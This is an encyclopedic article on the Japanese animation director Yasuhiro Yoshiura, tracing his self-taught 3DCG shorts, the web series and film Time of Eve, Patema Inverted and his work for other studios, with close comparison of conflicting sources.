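# Yasuhiro Yoshiura: from self-taught animator to director of Sing a Bit of Harmony

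## Who is Yasuhiro Yoshiura, and how did he begin making films alone?

Yasuhiro Yoshiura (吉浦康裕, born 3 April 1980) is a Japanese writer and director of animated science fiction. He taught himself three-dimensional computer graphics (3DCG), in which an artist builds a scene from digital models and films it with a virtual camera. He made his first short films almost alone while he was a student, and went on to make a web series, feature films and short works for larger studios. Most of his films are original stories that he wrote himself. He also did the editing and "photography" on many of them. In animation, photography means combining drawn figures, backgrounds and light into the finished shot.

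His main works as director are:

- *Noisy Birth* (2000), short film
- *Kikumana* (2001), short film
- *Aquatic Language* (*Mizu no Kotoba*, 2002), nine-minute short film
- *Pale Cocoon* (2006), 23-minute film released on DVD
- *Time of Eve* (from 2008), web series in six episodes, with a film version in 2010
- *Patema Inverted* (2013), feature film
- *Harmonie* (2014), short film for a programme that trains young animators
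- *Power Plant No. 33* and *Bureau of Proto Society* (2015), shorts for the online series Japan Animator Expo
- *Mobile Police Patlabor Reboot* (2016), short film
- *Sing a Bit of Harmony* (2021), feature film

Some reference works give Yoshiura's birthplace as Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, and others as Fukuoka, a city in the far south-west. The second group seem to have confused his birthplace with his home town, since Anime News Network's *Yasuhiro YOSHIURA* and the user-edited film database TMDB both list Hokkaido as his birthplace and Fukuoka as his home town. In *Go beyond seeing robots as "monster"*, an interview for the Japan Foundation (Ishizawa, 2022), Yoshiura says he grew up in Hokkaido, so he presumably spent at least part of his childhood there before moving south. He then studied in Fukuoka and, according to TMDB, graduated in 2003 from the design school that is now Kyushu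 University's Faculty of Design, which means he made everything up to and including *Aquatic Language* as a student.

### *Myst*, school theatre and a first computer

The thing that started him off was a computer game. In *Myst* (1993), by the brothers Rand and Robyn Miller, the player lands on a seemingly deserted island with nobody to act as guide, and solves puzzles to get into further worlds, as Atlas Obscura's *How Myst Taught a Generation of Gamers to Explore New Worlds* describes it. Yoshiura cared most about the island itself. He told Ishizawa that he loved exploring it, and loved its scenery in particular, and that it made him want to build a game of his own. (He places this in elementary school, which can't be quite right: he turned 13 in the spring of 1993 and the game came out that autumn, so he was already in junior high school.)

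He taught himself 3DCG on a program called Strata Studio Pro, according to the anime site Full Frontal, which interviewed him in 2023. The same company made StrataVision 3D, one of the two programs used to design and render the scenes in *Myst*, according to an essay on the academic publishing platform USC Scalar. As a teenager at home, he could therefore use software closely related to what had produced the images he admired.

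Sources differ on who paid for the computer. Yoshiura told Ishizawa that he spent all his savings on it, but according to Full Frontal, his grandparents gave him a Power Mac. The first version is more credible because it is in his own words (in translation), while the second comes from the interviewer's introduction. Still, the Power Mac and the grandparents are oddly specific details to get wrong. Maybe he and his grandparents both paid, or maybe there were two computers.

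Yoshiura was interested in stories before he was interested in computers. He wrote a novel as a primary school holiday project, but told A. H. (2014) in *Terrestrial Language*, an interview for the UK Anime Network, that he had copied it completely from the German children's author Michael Ende. His parents also bought him a series of illustrated science fiction books for children, which included Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* under the Japanese title "The Crazy Robot". That book stayed with him when he later created his own robot stories.

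Yoshiura also acted in his high school's drama club and continued acting at university. By his own account, this taught him how much depends on an interesting script and on the chemistry between actors. He told A. H. that he had never aimed at anime in particular. He liked drawing, the stage and expressing himself, and anime "came along later".

### How Koji Morimoto brought him to drawn animation

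For some years Yoshiura was interested only in computer graphics and had no interest in drawn animation. Koji Morimoto changed that. Morimoto (born 1959) had been assistant animation director on the film *Akira*, and later made increasingly experimental shorts and music videos at Studio 4°C. While Yoshiura was studying computer graphics he came across these shorts, in which flat, hand-drawn characters move through 3D environments, and he wanted to do the same. He told Full Frontal that Morimoto is the reason he still uses 2D animation at all. His favourite is *Extra*, a 1995 music video for the techno artist Ken Ishii. (The other model he names, Mamoru Oshii's film *Patlabor 2*, mattered more for how he plans his shots.)

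Yoshiura told Ishizawa that he reached college just as the technology for combining drawn animation with 3D graphics was taking off. He said the films he saw then made him realise he could make anime by putting characters and stories into the 3D worlds he already loved. The method also suited a student with a computer and no staff, because a room built as a digital model can be used for any number of shots from any angle, leaving only the characters to draw.

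By 2000, while still at college, Yoshiura was submitting shorts to *Digital Stadium*, a programme on the public broadcaster NHK that showed digital works sent in by the public. It gave a student in Fukuoka, far from the Tokyo studios, a way to reach a national audience without a producer or distributor. *Noisy Birth*, the earliest title in his filmography, dates from the same year and may well have been one of those submissions, though only the dates suggest this. Filmographies credit him as its director and add little else.

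### *Kikumana*

Much more is on record about *Kikumana* (2001), because he entered it for the 2002 Prix Ars Electronica, an international competition for digital art in Austria, and had to explain it. His statement for the entry, also titled *Kikumana* (Yoshiura, 2002), begins with a complaint about modern life. People shut themselves up in private worlds, he writes, and all these worlds have in common is a constant intake of the same information, which piles up in disorder until people struggle to recover "their half-lost selves". The film's heroine, Kikumana, tries and fails to find herself under these conditions. She behaves throughout as if she were giving a stage performance.

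This description contains little plot. Yoshiura's first aim was to make the audience feel a strange atmosphere, and he arranged the shots unpredictably so that nobody would get bored.

The statement is most useful on technique. Yoshiura drew Kikumana by hand, scanned the line drawings, coloured them on the computer and composited them into 3DCG spaces. He modelled everything else in 3D, but he thought drawing her would give her a real presence in those spaces. For the backgrounds he used radiosity, a rendering method that calculates how light scatters from one surface to the next. Artists normally want a smooth result, but he deliberately set the light diffusion low and kept the spotty moiré patterns this produced, because they made the picture look more like a painting. He then treated the rendered images as flat pictures and added lighting he knew was physically wrong. So at 21, with no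 professional experience, he had already stopped treating realism as the goal of computer graphics.

*Kikumana* won one of six honorary mentions in the computer animation and visual effects category, which had 248 entries and no separate class for students. The top prize went to Pixar's *Monsters, Inc.*, and the effects for David Fincher's *Panic Room* took one of the two awards just below it. In *Deeper and Richer*, the jury's published statement, Robertson writes that the five jurors chose *Kikumana* before learning that a 21-year-old student had made it in Strata 3D. One juror called it "flat out beautiful". Robertson praises its camera moves and its blend of drawing and 3D graphics, and names it as one of two honorary mentions that experimented with new ways of telling stories.

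Yoshiura is credited with the film's original concept, screenplay, music, sound effects and production. He did a smaller share of the work on each of his later films.

### *Aquatic Language*

Yoshiura's next short, *Aquatic Language*, runs nine minutes and takes place in a single café. It follows conversations among a waitress, a gossipy girl, a cool girl, a bookworm, a big man, a small man and the protagonist, and its subject is language and the need for it. Like *Kikumana*, it uses drawn figures, a 3D set and a restless camera, but it shows a group of people talking instead of one girl isolated in her own thoughts.

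Yoshiura told A. H. that the film came about because he was deep in student theatre at the time and wanted to animate a play. When Ishizawa asked about his move from computer graphics to anime, he said that his love of films and his time in the drama club had made it natural to start telling stories, and that the warm reception of his university work had set him thinking about a move towards anime. He had already shown an actor's interest in timing in *Kikumana*, before he turned to dialogue. He conceived Kikumana as a performer on a stage, and his 2002 statement dwells on the pauses between her actions, which he timed carefully to make her acting believable.

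Yoshiura wrote and directed *Aquatic Language* and voiced its protagonist, but the film is full of dialogue, so he needed other people. Six others voiced the remaining characters, and one of them, Satoshi Watanabe, also composed the music. Yoshiura went on to make a habit of taking a small part himself.

NHK broadcast the film on 26 October 2002 in a ten-minute slot on one of its satellite channels. It won an Excellent Work Award at the Tokyo International Anime Fair in 2003. It was also a jury selection in the *Digital Art (Non Interactive Art) Division* of the sixth Japan Media Arts Festival, a more modest honour shared by over thirty titles and ranked below the Grand Prize and the Excellence Awards. (*Panic Room*, which had finished above *Kikumana* in Austria, was another selection.) More importantly for his career, Yoshiura thought that people talking in one shop would work as a series,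 and he later expanded the idea into *Time of Eve*.

That same year, Makoto Shinkai released *Voices of a Distant Star*, a science fiction short that he had also made largely by himself, on a home computer. Full Frontal groups the two men together as artists who used independent shorts to break into commercial animation, and credits Shinkai's film with getting the whole movement noticed. There is little evidence that Shinkai influenced Yoshiura's style, since *Kikumana* was finished before *Voices of a Distant Star* came out, and Yoshiura traces his mixture of drawing and 3DCG to Morimoto. Shinkai more plausibly helped him by having just shown the industry that a film made this way could find an audience.

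### *Pale Cocoon* and the name Studio Rikka

*Pale Cocoon* was his first film after graduation and the first to go on sale. At 23 minutes, it is more than twice as long as *Aquatic Language*, and it has a proper science fiction plot. People live in a decaying, wholly artificial world and have lost track of their own history. The sea and the sky can be seen only in old records. The synopsis in Movie Tracker's *Pale Cocoon (movie)* introduces Ura, who restores such records for a Bureau of Record Excavation and is fascinated by the world they show, and Riko, who watches him from a slight distance. The blogger Chris (2011) recounts in *Pale Cocoon* how one restored file makes Ura doubt what he knows and climb towards the surface to see for himself. Information is a problem again, as it was in *Kikumana*, but Ura has too little of it rather than too much.

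Yoshiura wrote and directed *Pale Cocoon* and voiced a co-worker. This time an outside composer, Toru Okada, wrote the music, and the company Directions cooperated on the production. Morimoto's influence was still plain enough that Full Frontal's interviewer told Yoshiura a viewer who missed the credits might take it for a Morimoto film, and Yoshiura did not object.

The usual release date for *Pale Cocoon* is 18 January 2006, and Full Frontal also gives 2006. But Movie Tracker lists 29 October 2005, and a copy of a fan-edited anime database lists 10 December 2005. The earlier dates could refer to screenings before the DVD went on sale, but neither database names an event for its date, so 2006 is the safer year for the release. Another page of the fan database, *Yoshiura, Yasuhiro*, credits the film with the best film award at the Nihonbashi Film Festival. This is weak evidence for the prize,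 much weaker than the evidence for the two earlier shorts' awards.

Sources also differ over whether *Pale Cocoon* counts as his debut. Full Frontal calls it his commercial debut, while the short biography printed with Ishizawa's interview calls it self-produced and lists *Time of Eve* (2008) as his "directorial debut". Both descriptions of *Pale Cocoon* fit, because he sold it commercially but made it on his own initiative, as he had his student films.

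Sources disagree about when Yoshiura began using the name Studio Rikka, under which he works as an independent director. Full Frontal says he adopted it around the time of *Time of Eve*, but film databases credit Studio Rikka with *Pale Cocoon*, and some also credit it with *Aquatic Language*. Database editors often apply a director's later company name to earlier work, so the *Aquatic Language* credit from 2002 is weak evidence. The *Pale Cocoon* credit is stronger because it appears beside one for Directions, a real production partner on the film, and Yoshiura may well have been using the name by 2006. Whenever he adopted it, the name at first referred only to him as a freelancer. According to TMDB, he moved to Tokyo after *Pale Cocoon*.

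## How did Time of Eve grow from a web series into a film?

*Time of Eve* is set in the future, probably in Japan. Robots have long been in everyday use, and androids, which look exactly like people except for a ring over their heads, have just come into use. Owners treat their androids as household appliances, and a campaign group called the Robot Ethics Committee wants to keep it that way. But some people feel for their androids. According to the synopsis from Pied Piper, Inc. (2014), the film's overseas distributor, others call these people "android-holics" and see them as a social problem.

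Rikuo, a high school student, has always used androids as tools. In the activity log of Sammy, his family's android, he finds a phrase he can't explain, "Are you enjoying the Time of Eve?" He and his friend Masaki trace her movements to a café of that name. Nagi runs it, and her main rule is that guests must not treat humans and androids differently. Androids hide their rings inside, and the door locks for two minutes after anyone leaves so that nobody can follow them and find out whether they are human. Neither the boys nor the audience can tell by looking who is an android. Each of the six episodes focuses on one or two characters, and much of the suspense comes from working out which of them are androids.

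### One room, because it saved work

Yoshiura told A. H. that the series was "born out of restrictions". He had agreed to make an animated series, but he was an independent director with limited means, and he thought keeping everything in one location would take less energy. He then looked for a story that would fit and thought of Isaac Asimov's robot novels. He already had a model for the setting in *Aquatic Language*.

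He gave Ishizawa a different account in 2022, saying that *Time of Eve* came from his wish to tell a story like Asimov's, and that youthful ambition led him to try things not normally accepted in commercial anime, such as a slow, independent-film pace and a single setting for the whole story. In his first account, the single room was a way to save effort. That account is probably closer to how the work began, because he gave it eight years earlier, it's less flattering, and it explains why a director who loved building 3D worlds would confine himself to one shop. But he had known Asimov's robots since childhood, so it isn't surprising that he turned to them first.

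Yoshiura wanted a lighter tone than Asimov's. He told Ishizawa that he mixed in the hazy emotions of adolescence, which he considers typical of anime, and sitcom elements from *Osama no Restaurant* ("The King's Restaurant"), a 1995 television series by Koki Mitani.

### How the Three Laws drive the plots

Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are fictional rules built into every robot, in strict order of priority:

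1. A robot must not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the first law.
3. It must protect itself, unless this would break either of the other two.

Yoshiura admired the kind of mystery these rules allow. In Full Frontal's *Interview Yasuhiro Yoshiura*, he described his favorite type of Asimov story as one in which a robot behaves oddly and causes chaos, and the reader gradually discovers that it had its own logic. He said he saw Asimov's work as something to reproduce on screen more than as an influence.

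In the second episode, Sammy denies visiting the café, and Rikuo can't believe that an android would lie to him. Masaki makes Rikuo recite the Three Laws, and they realise that none forbids lying. Shimei, an android who is bringing up a little girl, later explains that people sometimes keep secrets to protect the people dearest to them. An android can do the same without breaking the Laws, provided nobody comes to harm and nobody has ordered it to tell the truth.

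The last episode is about Masaki, whose family owns an old robot called THX, or Tex. When Masaki was small and his parents' marriage was failing, Tex comforted him. His father, a senior figure in the Ethics Committee, overheard this, ordered the robot never to speak again, and told the boy it was broken. Masaki feels that Tex let him down when he most needed it, and has decided that robots have no feelings. In the present, the committee sends an undercover android to investigate the café, where Tex has already gone by itself. Tex recognises the android, breaks its silence and confronts the android until it withdraws. Tex then tells Masaki that it always wanted to be by his side, and stops speaking again.

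Nearly all of this follows from the laws. Tex stayed silent because the second law required obedience to the father's command, and Masaki had mistaken that silence for indifference. The first law overrides the command when obeying it would expose a human to harm, so once Tex judges that Masaki is in danger, Tex has to act, even if that means speaking. When the danger has passed, the command applies again and Tex goes quiet.

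The laws don't fully explain Tex's behavior. If emotional pain counted as harm, Tex should have spoken years earlier, because its silence hurt Masaki. The episode only makes sense if harm means something closer to physical danger, or if a father's strict command outweighs a child's unhappiness. The laws also don't require Tex's last words to Masaki, which protect nobody. Those words are the best evidence in the episode that Tex has wishes of its own, and Yoshiura places them in the brief moment when the laws allow it to speak.

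### "What's wrong with being a robot?"

Many robots in science fiction long to become human. Yoshiura told Ishizawa that he always asked what's wrong with being a robot, and that he doesn't let the robots in his films say they want to be human without "a very good reason".

In the third episode, Yoshiura writes two androids who pass for human for practical reasons, without wishing to be human or treating it as a higher state. Koji and Rina are a couple who meet at the café. Each believes the other is human and is afraid of losing the other if the truth comes out. Koji first befriended Rina because she resembled his owner, and he wanted to learn how to be a better boyfriend to the owner. Rina was a bodyguard whose master had her illegally modified and then abandoned her when she was damaged, so she can't go back to the manufacturer for repairs.

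Yoshiura also said in 2022 that it would be dangerous to think of a robot as no different from a human. He argued that people should accept that it exists in the world as a robot and not try to push it out. He reasoned that fundamentally different beings can never understand each other completely, and that people who try to make everyone like themselves may reject whatever remains different.

This is a little hard to reconcile with the café's house rule of making no distinction between humans and androids. One way to do so is to separate what the guests believe from how they behave. Nagi asks for equal treatment, not for anyone to think that androids are human, and the boys go on treating Koji and Rina well after learning what they are. Yoshiura's own example, Pixar's *Finding Nemo*, supports this reading. Nemo's friends can see that one of his fins is small, and Yoshiura loves the film because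 they neither exclude him nor treat him differently. In the café, though, the guests often don't know who is an android, because the androids hide their rings. That makes it easier to treat everyone alike, but it doesn't test whether people can accept a robot as a robot. The scenes where Rikuo has to face Sammy at home, with her ring showing, are more demanding.

### Who did what

For a series director, Yoshiura still did an unusual amount of the work himself. Anime News Network credits him on the web version with the story, script, storyboard, episode direction, 3DCG, editing, photography and sound direction.

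The staff list that Pied Piper, Inc. published for the film credits Osamu Ono and Yasufumi Matsumoto with "3D modeling assistance" and two more people with "art direction assistance". Nobody is listed as head of either department, which suggests that Yoshiura led both himself. He had two assistant directors, Nobuyuki Ando and Shuichi Akui.

The credits don't list who made the layouts, the plans that set the camera position, background and placement of characters in each shot. Yoshiura often makes his layouts in 3DCG, using a view of the digital set as the plan. He probably did so here, since he was responsible for the storyboard and the 3DCG.

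Other people did most of the work on the characters. Ryusuke Chayama designed them and supervised the key animation, the drawings that fix the main poses in a movement. Kumiko Ohtani checked those drawings, and Akiko Inoue chose the colours. Code helped with the animation and Wish with the painting; both were apparently outside companies. Yoshiura himself handled the series' photography, the stage at which the finished drawings were placed in the 3D café. Toru Okada, who had scored *Pale Cocoon*, wrote the music, Kazumi Ohkubo made the sound effects, and Masashi Furuya mixed the sound.

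Directions, which had cooperated on *Pale Cocoon*, produced *Time of Eve*, with Tom Nagae as producer and Studio Rikka named as the animation studio. The people behind the later crowdfunding campaign told Leathers (2013) that Directions wasn't a mainstream anime company and had made the series outside the usual production system. They said they had wanted from the start to reach fans directly, including fans abroad, through streaming, independent screenings and DVD sales.

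They did spend money on the cast, which made sense for a series made up mostly of people talking in a room. Jun Fukuyama, who voices Rikuo, had already played leading roles in well-known television anime such as *Code Geass*, and Rie Tanaka, who plays Sammy, had appeared in *Gundam Seed*.

### Three million views

Yahoo! Japan put the first episode online on 1 August 2008. The American streaming site Crunchyroll followed within a few months, with English and French subtitles. The episodes range from 15 to 27 minutes, which a fixed television slot wouldn't have allowed.

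The first three episodes came out in August, October and December 2008, but the fourth did not follow until 1 May 2009. The fifth came out in July and the last on 18 September 2009. The series took more than 13 months to appear, probably because the staff was small and one man did so many jobs. Directions also sold the episodes on separate DVDs from January 2009, long before the story was complete.

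By early February 2010, the series had passed 3 million views in Japan alone, according to *Time of EVE*, a press sheet for the film from the Consulate General of Japan in Vancouver. That is an average of half a million views per episode. There were fewer viewers than views, since many fans must have watched several episodes or rewatched some. Still, this was a large audience for a new story by a director who had not made a television series.

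In 2010 the series won an Excellence Award for original video animation at the Tokyo Anime Awards. Festivals abroad had been screening it since about its first month, and by the end of 2009 it had been shown in France, Italy, Switzerland, Israel and Britain. But Yoshiura told Ishizawa that people often said the story felt like an old science fiction novel, because most of them then thought of AI only as fiction.

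### Turning six stories into one

When the producer first suggested a film, Yoshiura didn't think it was possible. He told A. H. that he had six independent stories and that simply joining them wouldn't work. He cut some scenes and added others to extend the themes, and tried to keep the audience from noticing the changes. The film is 106 minutes long and opened on 6 March 2010 in Tokyo and Osaka.

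*Time of Eve Film Creators Launch Kickstarter for International Blu-ray* (Loveridge, 2013) lists the film's additions as new scenes, a new ending and a theme song by the pop group Kalafina. The new ending shows how Yoshiura tried to connect the stories. The web series closes with an unseen customer walking into the café. In the film, Nagi goes home after the credits and talks to Shiotsuki, who created the first androids and whom she treats as her father. She tells him he ought to be pleased, because his "children" are laughing with humans. The audience learns that the café is part of a longer effort by the two of them, so the separate visits look like parts of one story.

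The film also shows more of Dr Ashimori, who has an agent watching the café. She argues with Shiotsuki and, in another scene, beats an android with a pipe. A montage during the credits fills in events from before the story begins. Yoshiura gives much of this background in brief images with little or no explanation, so fans have had to piece together the history of the androids. A single viewing doesn't make clear who built Sammy or why.

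According to the press sheet from the Consulate General of Japan in Vancouver, the premiere broke the opening-day record at Theater Daiya, a cinema in Tokyo's Ikebukuro district, and cinemas in Nagoya, Sapporo and Fukuoka also showed the film. One cinema's record is weak evidence of national takings, but the Japan Media Arts Festival's profile of the director, *Yoshiura, Yasuhiro*, calls the film "a long-running success", which suggests that people kept going to see it after the first weekend. By then there was also a comic, a novel, a fan book and a special coffee blend.

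The film received respectable but modest honours. The same festival made it a Jury Selection in 2010, the level *Aquatic Language* had reached eight years earlier. The Pusan International Film Festival in South Korea invited it, and the New York International Children's Film Festival selected it for competition in 2011. (The press sheet dates the Pusan invitation to 2011, but another list of the film's screenings gives 2010, which is more likely because the film had been on sale in Japan for over a year by autumn 2011.) Yoshiura told A. H. that in the end he was glad to have made the film because more people saw the story.

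### The crowdfunded disc

Overseas viewers had few ways to own the film. The Japanese Blu-ray had no English subtitles, and an international edition would have to earn back all its costs abroad. The campaign team told Leathers that they had tested the market by releasing the film on the iTunes Store in English-speaking countries in December 2011. Reviews were warm, but sales fell far short of what the industry considers necessary for a Blu-ray, so they shelved the idea. In December 2012, they began selling discs of the original web series directly to American and European fans, and they changed their minds when the discs drew more interest than they had expected.

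In May 2013, Directions, Studio Rikka and Pied Piper asked for $18,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and raised it in less than 24 hours. By 22 June, 2,711 backers had pledged a final total of $215,433 (Loveridge, 2013, *Time of Eve BD Raises US$215,433, Hires NYAV Post for Dub*). This was more than the $201,164 that fans had pledged for *Kick-Heart*, a short film by the established director Masaaki Yuasa. The *Kick-Heart* campaign had encouraged the *Time of Eve* team to try crowdfunding.

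An average pledge of about $79 is high for a film that people could already buy as a download, and it helps explain the disappointing iTunes sales. The film had a fairly small following outside Japan, but its fans were willing to pay well for a good physical edition. As the total rose, the team encouraged more pledges by adding an English dub, subtitles in more languages, Yoshiura's two earlier shorts and a translated fan book with a new story by him about Sammy. Anime News Network's *New Time of Eve Kickstarter Stretch Goal Includes Fan Book* (2013) reported that the campaign had raised $114,668 with 11 days to go, so nearly half the money arrived in those last days.

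These extras took time to make. The plan was to send backers the disc in January 2014 and sell it to the public that spring, but public sales began only on 31 October 2014. Pied Piper, Inc. said production took 18 months. Justin Sevakis, who prepared the disc, called it "easily the most complicated disc I've ever authored", with 20 subtitle tracks for the main film and more than 48,000 files.

Yoshiura told Ishizawa that he thought the film appealed abroad because he deliberately modelled it on Western science fiction novels, and because its characters, like those in a Hollywood script, act for reasons instead of being carried along by emotion. That may be part of the reason, but the producers had also been courting foreign viewers since 2008, which most small Japanese productions of the time did not do.

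### Why there is no sequel

The film's open ending leaves room for more, and the Japan Media Arts Festival's entry for *Time of EVE The Movie* describes the film as the full version of the "first season", which implies that someone had a second season in mind.

During the Kickstarter campaign, Yoshiura recorded a video for backers in which, Anime News Network reported, he said he might return to the series and described what he still wanted to tell about its characters. But he had just finished *Patema Inverted* and was already working on *Harmonie*. In February 2014 he told A. H. that he was thinking about a sequel, but that people liked *Time of Eve* for its story and he had no good ideas for another one. He doesn't seem to have seen money as the main obstacle. The campaign had just shown that a few thousand people would pay for more *Time of Eve*, although the $215,000 it raised for a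 disc was far less than a new film would cost.

No sequel has followed. The American distributor AnimEigo reissued *Time of Eve* in December 2024. According to SciFi Japan's *AnimEigo Announces TIME OF EVE Blu-ray Home Media Release*, the edition includes both the film and the six original episodes, so English-speaking viewers can now compare the two versions.

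## What did he do with Patema Inverted and his work for other studios?

Yoshiura took the idea for *Patema Inverted* (2013) from his childhood in Hokkaido. He told Ishizawa that he once lay in a field looking up at a huge sky and felt he was falling into it. He thought this was normal, but other people told him they had never felt anything like it. He realised a story about it might seem new to them.

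He first imagined a disaster film in which the world turns upside down one day and only people inside buildings survive. He told O'Keeffe, who interviewed him for *Tokyo Weekender* in 2013, that this would have taken a Hollywood-sized budget, so he concentrated on one heroine instead. He quickly sketched the image that became the poster, a girl and a boy clinging to each other in mid-air. As with the single café in *Time of Eve*, he chose a smaller and probably better idea because he lacked money.

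The disaster remains in the film as backstory. In 2067, a scientific experiment to draw energy from gravity fails, and most people and objects fall into the sky. Generations later, Patema lives in a community of underground tunnels. While exploring a forbidden zone, she falls down a shaft and comes out in Aiga, a land of open fields where everything is upside down to her. Age (also spelled Eiji), a student there, grabs her before she can fall into the sky. Aiga is a dictatorship whose schools teach that the sky swallowed sinners, and its leader, Izamura, hunts people like Patema.

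Age rescues Patema from Izamura's tower, and the two of them fall upwards until they hit a mechanical ceiling that projects artificial stars. The ending reveals that the ceiling is there because Aiga is itself underground. The experiment reversed the gravity of Aiga's people, so Patema has been the right way up all along.

### Whose gravity is reversed?

Yoshiura said the hardest part was getting his own team to understand the premise. Each character has their own direction of gravity, whereas in the usual story of this kind, characters arrive somewhere and gravity changes for everybody. When Patema and Age are in the same room, she falls towards the ceiling and he falls towards the floor. One person who saw drawings of Patema sitting on a ceiling asked why her hair wasn't hanging down towards the ground, but her hair falls towards the ceiling too. Yoshiura and the staff spent a long time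 explaining and discussing the concept using image boards, the paintings that establish how a film will look. Even then, the artists struggled to convey height when one character could fall into what the other saw as the sky.

Yoshiura told Ishizawa that Patema is the only one whose gravity is reversed. That description fits most of the scenes in Aiga, but her whole community shares her gravity, as do the objects she brings with her.

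He also set a rule that when two people with opposite gravities hold on to each other, the heavier one pulls the lighter one along. The closer they are in weight, the slower they fall.

Ordinary mechanics puts numbers on this (author's own calculation, with invented weights). Suppose one person has a mass m1 of 55 kg and the other a mass m2 of 45 kg. Their weights pull in opposite directions, so the force left over is g(m1 − m2), where g is the normal acceleration of a falling body, about 9.8 m/s². That force has to move both of them, so their acceleration is:

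a = g(m1 − m2)/(m1 + m2) = 9.8 × 10/100 = 0.98 m/s²

This acceleration is a tenth of normal. If they fell ten metres together, they would land about as hard as someone jumping off a one-metre wall. If they weighed 51 kg and 49 kg, the acceleration would be a fiftieth of normal, and if they weighed the same, they would float.

Nicoll notes in a review of the film, *If the sky that we look upon should tumble and fall*, that Age and Patema weigh almost the same. This is why they drift up on a light breeze when he first takes her hand, and can escape a patrol in enormous leaps. Yoshiura applies the same rule to a flying craft built by Age's father. It rises because it carries weights with Patema's kind of gravity, and Age and Patema bring it down by releasing the weights.

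Yoshiura admitted to Ishizawa that the idea is scientifically outrageous, but he wanted it to be consistent and did most of the checking himself. At a screening in Edinburgh, he said he kept the gravity rules very simple because the story was complicated, according to All the Anime's *Patema Inverted Director Yasuhiro Yoshiura Meets Scotland* (2014).

### The production

Yoshiura created the story and wrote the script for *Patema Inverted*. According to SciFi Japan's *PATEMA INVERTED Press Notes*, he also did the storyboards, layouts and compositing, and shared the cinematography and editing with Eiji Tsuchida. He told O'Keeffe that he'd had "a few more people" to help him than before, and that they worked side by side, so he could easily see what everyone was doing.

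Several of the crew had worked on *Time of Eve*. Ryusuke Chayama supplied the character concepts, Kumiko Ohtani supervised animation and Akiko Inoue again chose the colours. Among the newcomers, Daisuke Mataga designed the final characters and directed the animation, Yuji Kaneko was art director, and Hidekazu Akui directed the computer graphics. Michiru Oshima wrote the music. Akira Yamaoka, known for the *Silent Hill* horror games, designed the sound and reused the siren from the series.

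Much of the writing and some of the songs in the film are in Esperanto, a language invented for international use. Yoshiura said in Edinburgh that he chose it because few people understand it, so it could stand for a truth that both societies have lost. When an audience member there asked whether the film had too much detail, he laughed and said its spirit was in the detail.

Purple Cow Studio Japan produced the animation for *Patema Inverted*. It was also one of five companies in the production committee, the group of investors that finances a Japanese film and shares the rights. The others were Directions, Good Smile Company, Kids Station and Asmik Ace, which distributed the film in Japan.

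The film was preceded by a web series, *Patema Inverted: Beginning of the Day*, released in four episodes of six or seven minutes between February and August 2012. Anime News Network (2014) called the film an adaptation of the series. The press notes describe the series as the film's backstory, which is probably more accurate, since they come from the distributor. The online format was familiar to viewers who had followed *Time of Eve* that way.

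### Festivals, prizes and a weak villain

*Patema Inverted* had its world premiere on 13 June 2013 at the Annecy International Animated Film Festival in France, where it screened out of competition. Tickets sold out within hours, and the question session afterwards ran for more than an hour, according to Tokyo Otaku Mode's *Director Yoshiura Gets Roaring Applause at “Patema Inverted” World Premiere in Annecy*. The Tokyo International Film Festival showed it in October, and the 99-minute film opened in Japanese cinemas on 9 November.

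*Patema Inverted* won the Judge's Award and the Audience Award at Scotland Loves Animation in October 2013. Loveridge (2013) reported in *Patema Inverted Anime Film Wins at Scotland Loves Animation Fest* that the judges praised its use of perspective and gravity. A year later it won the Youth Jury Prize in the Feature Film category at the 31st Chicago International Children's Film Festival, as Hanashiro (2014) reported in *Giovanni's Island, Patema Inverted Win at Chicago Int'l Children's Film Festival*. Some reference works credit this prize to the Chicago International Film Festival, which is a different event.

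Critics liked the central idea more than the plot around it. In *Patema Inverted*, a review for Anime News Network, Ciolek gave the film a B+ but pointed out that Izamura, the first dedicated villain in Yoshiura's work, is one more power-mad dictator with a taste for sadistic experiments. Ciolek also found Aiga too familiar, with its propaganda, deadened citizens and red-eyed soldiers. In a review for Ganriki, also titled *Patema Inverted*, Yegulalp complained of a "cardboard villain" and overly convenient plotting, but thought the visual ideas made up for much of this.

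The objection is fair, and the flaw matters more in a Yoshiura film than it might elsewhere, because he takes pride in characters who have reasons for what they do. Izamura has a good reason to kill, since he knows how small Aiga really is and wants to keep it secret. But the film spends more time on his hatred of Patema's people and his obsession with her, so he comes across as a madman rather than a ruler with something to hide. By contrast, the father who silences the family robot in *Time of Eve* thinks he's helping his son.

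Sources disagree about whether *Patema Inverted* was Yoshiura's first feature. O'Keeffe called it his "feature debut" and Full Frontal his first feature-length movie, but Nippon Connection's *Patema Inverted*, a page from a festival of Japanese film in Germany, calls the 2010 *Time of Eve* film his first. That film is seven minutes longer, so by length Nippon Connection is right. But Yoshiura made it from six existing web episodes. *Patema Inverted* was the first feature he planned as a single story for the cinema, which is presumably what the other sources mean.

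### From an *Evangelion* aquarium to *Harmonie*

Yoshiura had begun taking jobs on other people's productions well before this. In 2009, while *Time of Eve* was still coming out, he worked on *Evangelion: 2.0 You Can (Not) Advance*, the second film in Hideaki Anno's remake of his giant-robot series. A line producer he was working with also worked for Anno's company, Studio Khara, and asked Yoshiura for some drawings.

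Yoshiura designed sets and drew some backgrounds, including those for an aquatic laboratory. He told Full Frontal that Anno had asked him to imagine a scene that showed a lot about humanity's destiny. When Yoshiura saw the finished film, he was surprised to find the characters having a picnic there.

*Harmonie* (2014) was much more his own. He made it through Anime Mirai, a scheme in which studios trained young animators on the job while making half-hour films. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs funded the scheme, partly because studios were sending so much work overseas that young people in Japan had fewer chances to learn. Loo (2013), in *Ultra Super Pictures, A-1, Shinei, Studio 4°C Make Anime Mirai 2014*, reported that 15 companies submitted 17 proposals and four won 38 million yen (about $370,000) each. One of the four was Yoshiura's, for the studio Ultra Super Pictures.

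The funding came with an obligation to teach, but Yoshiura could still write and direct an original story. Anime News Network also credits him with the editing, photography and design work. Atsushi Ikariya designed the characters and directed the animation, assisted by Mataga, who had worked on *Patema Inverted*. The story takes place in a class of 34 students. Akio, who spends his time talking about anime with his friends, wonders about the world of Juri, a popular girl across the room, and one day he enters it.

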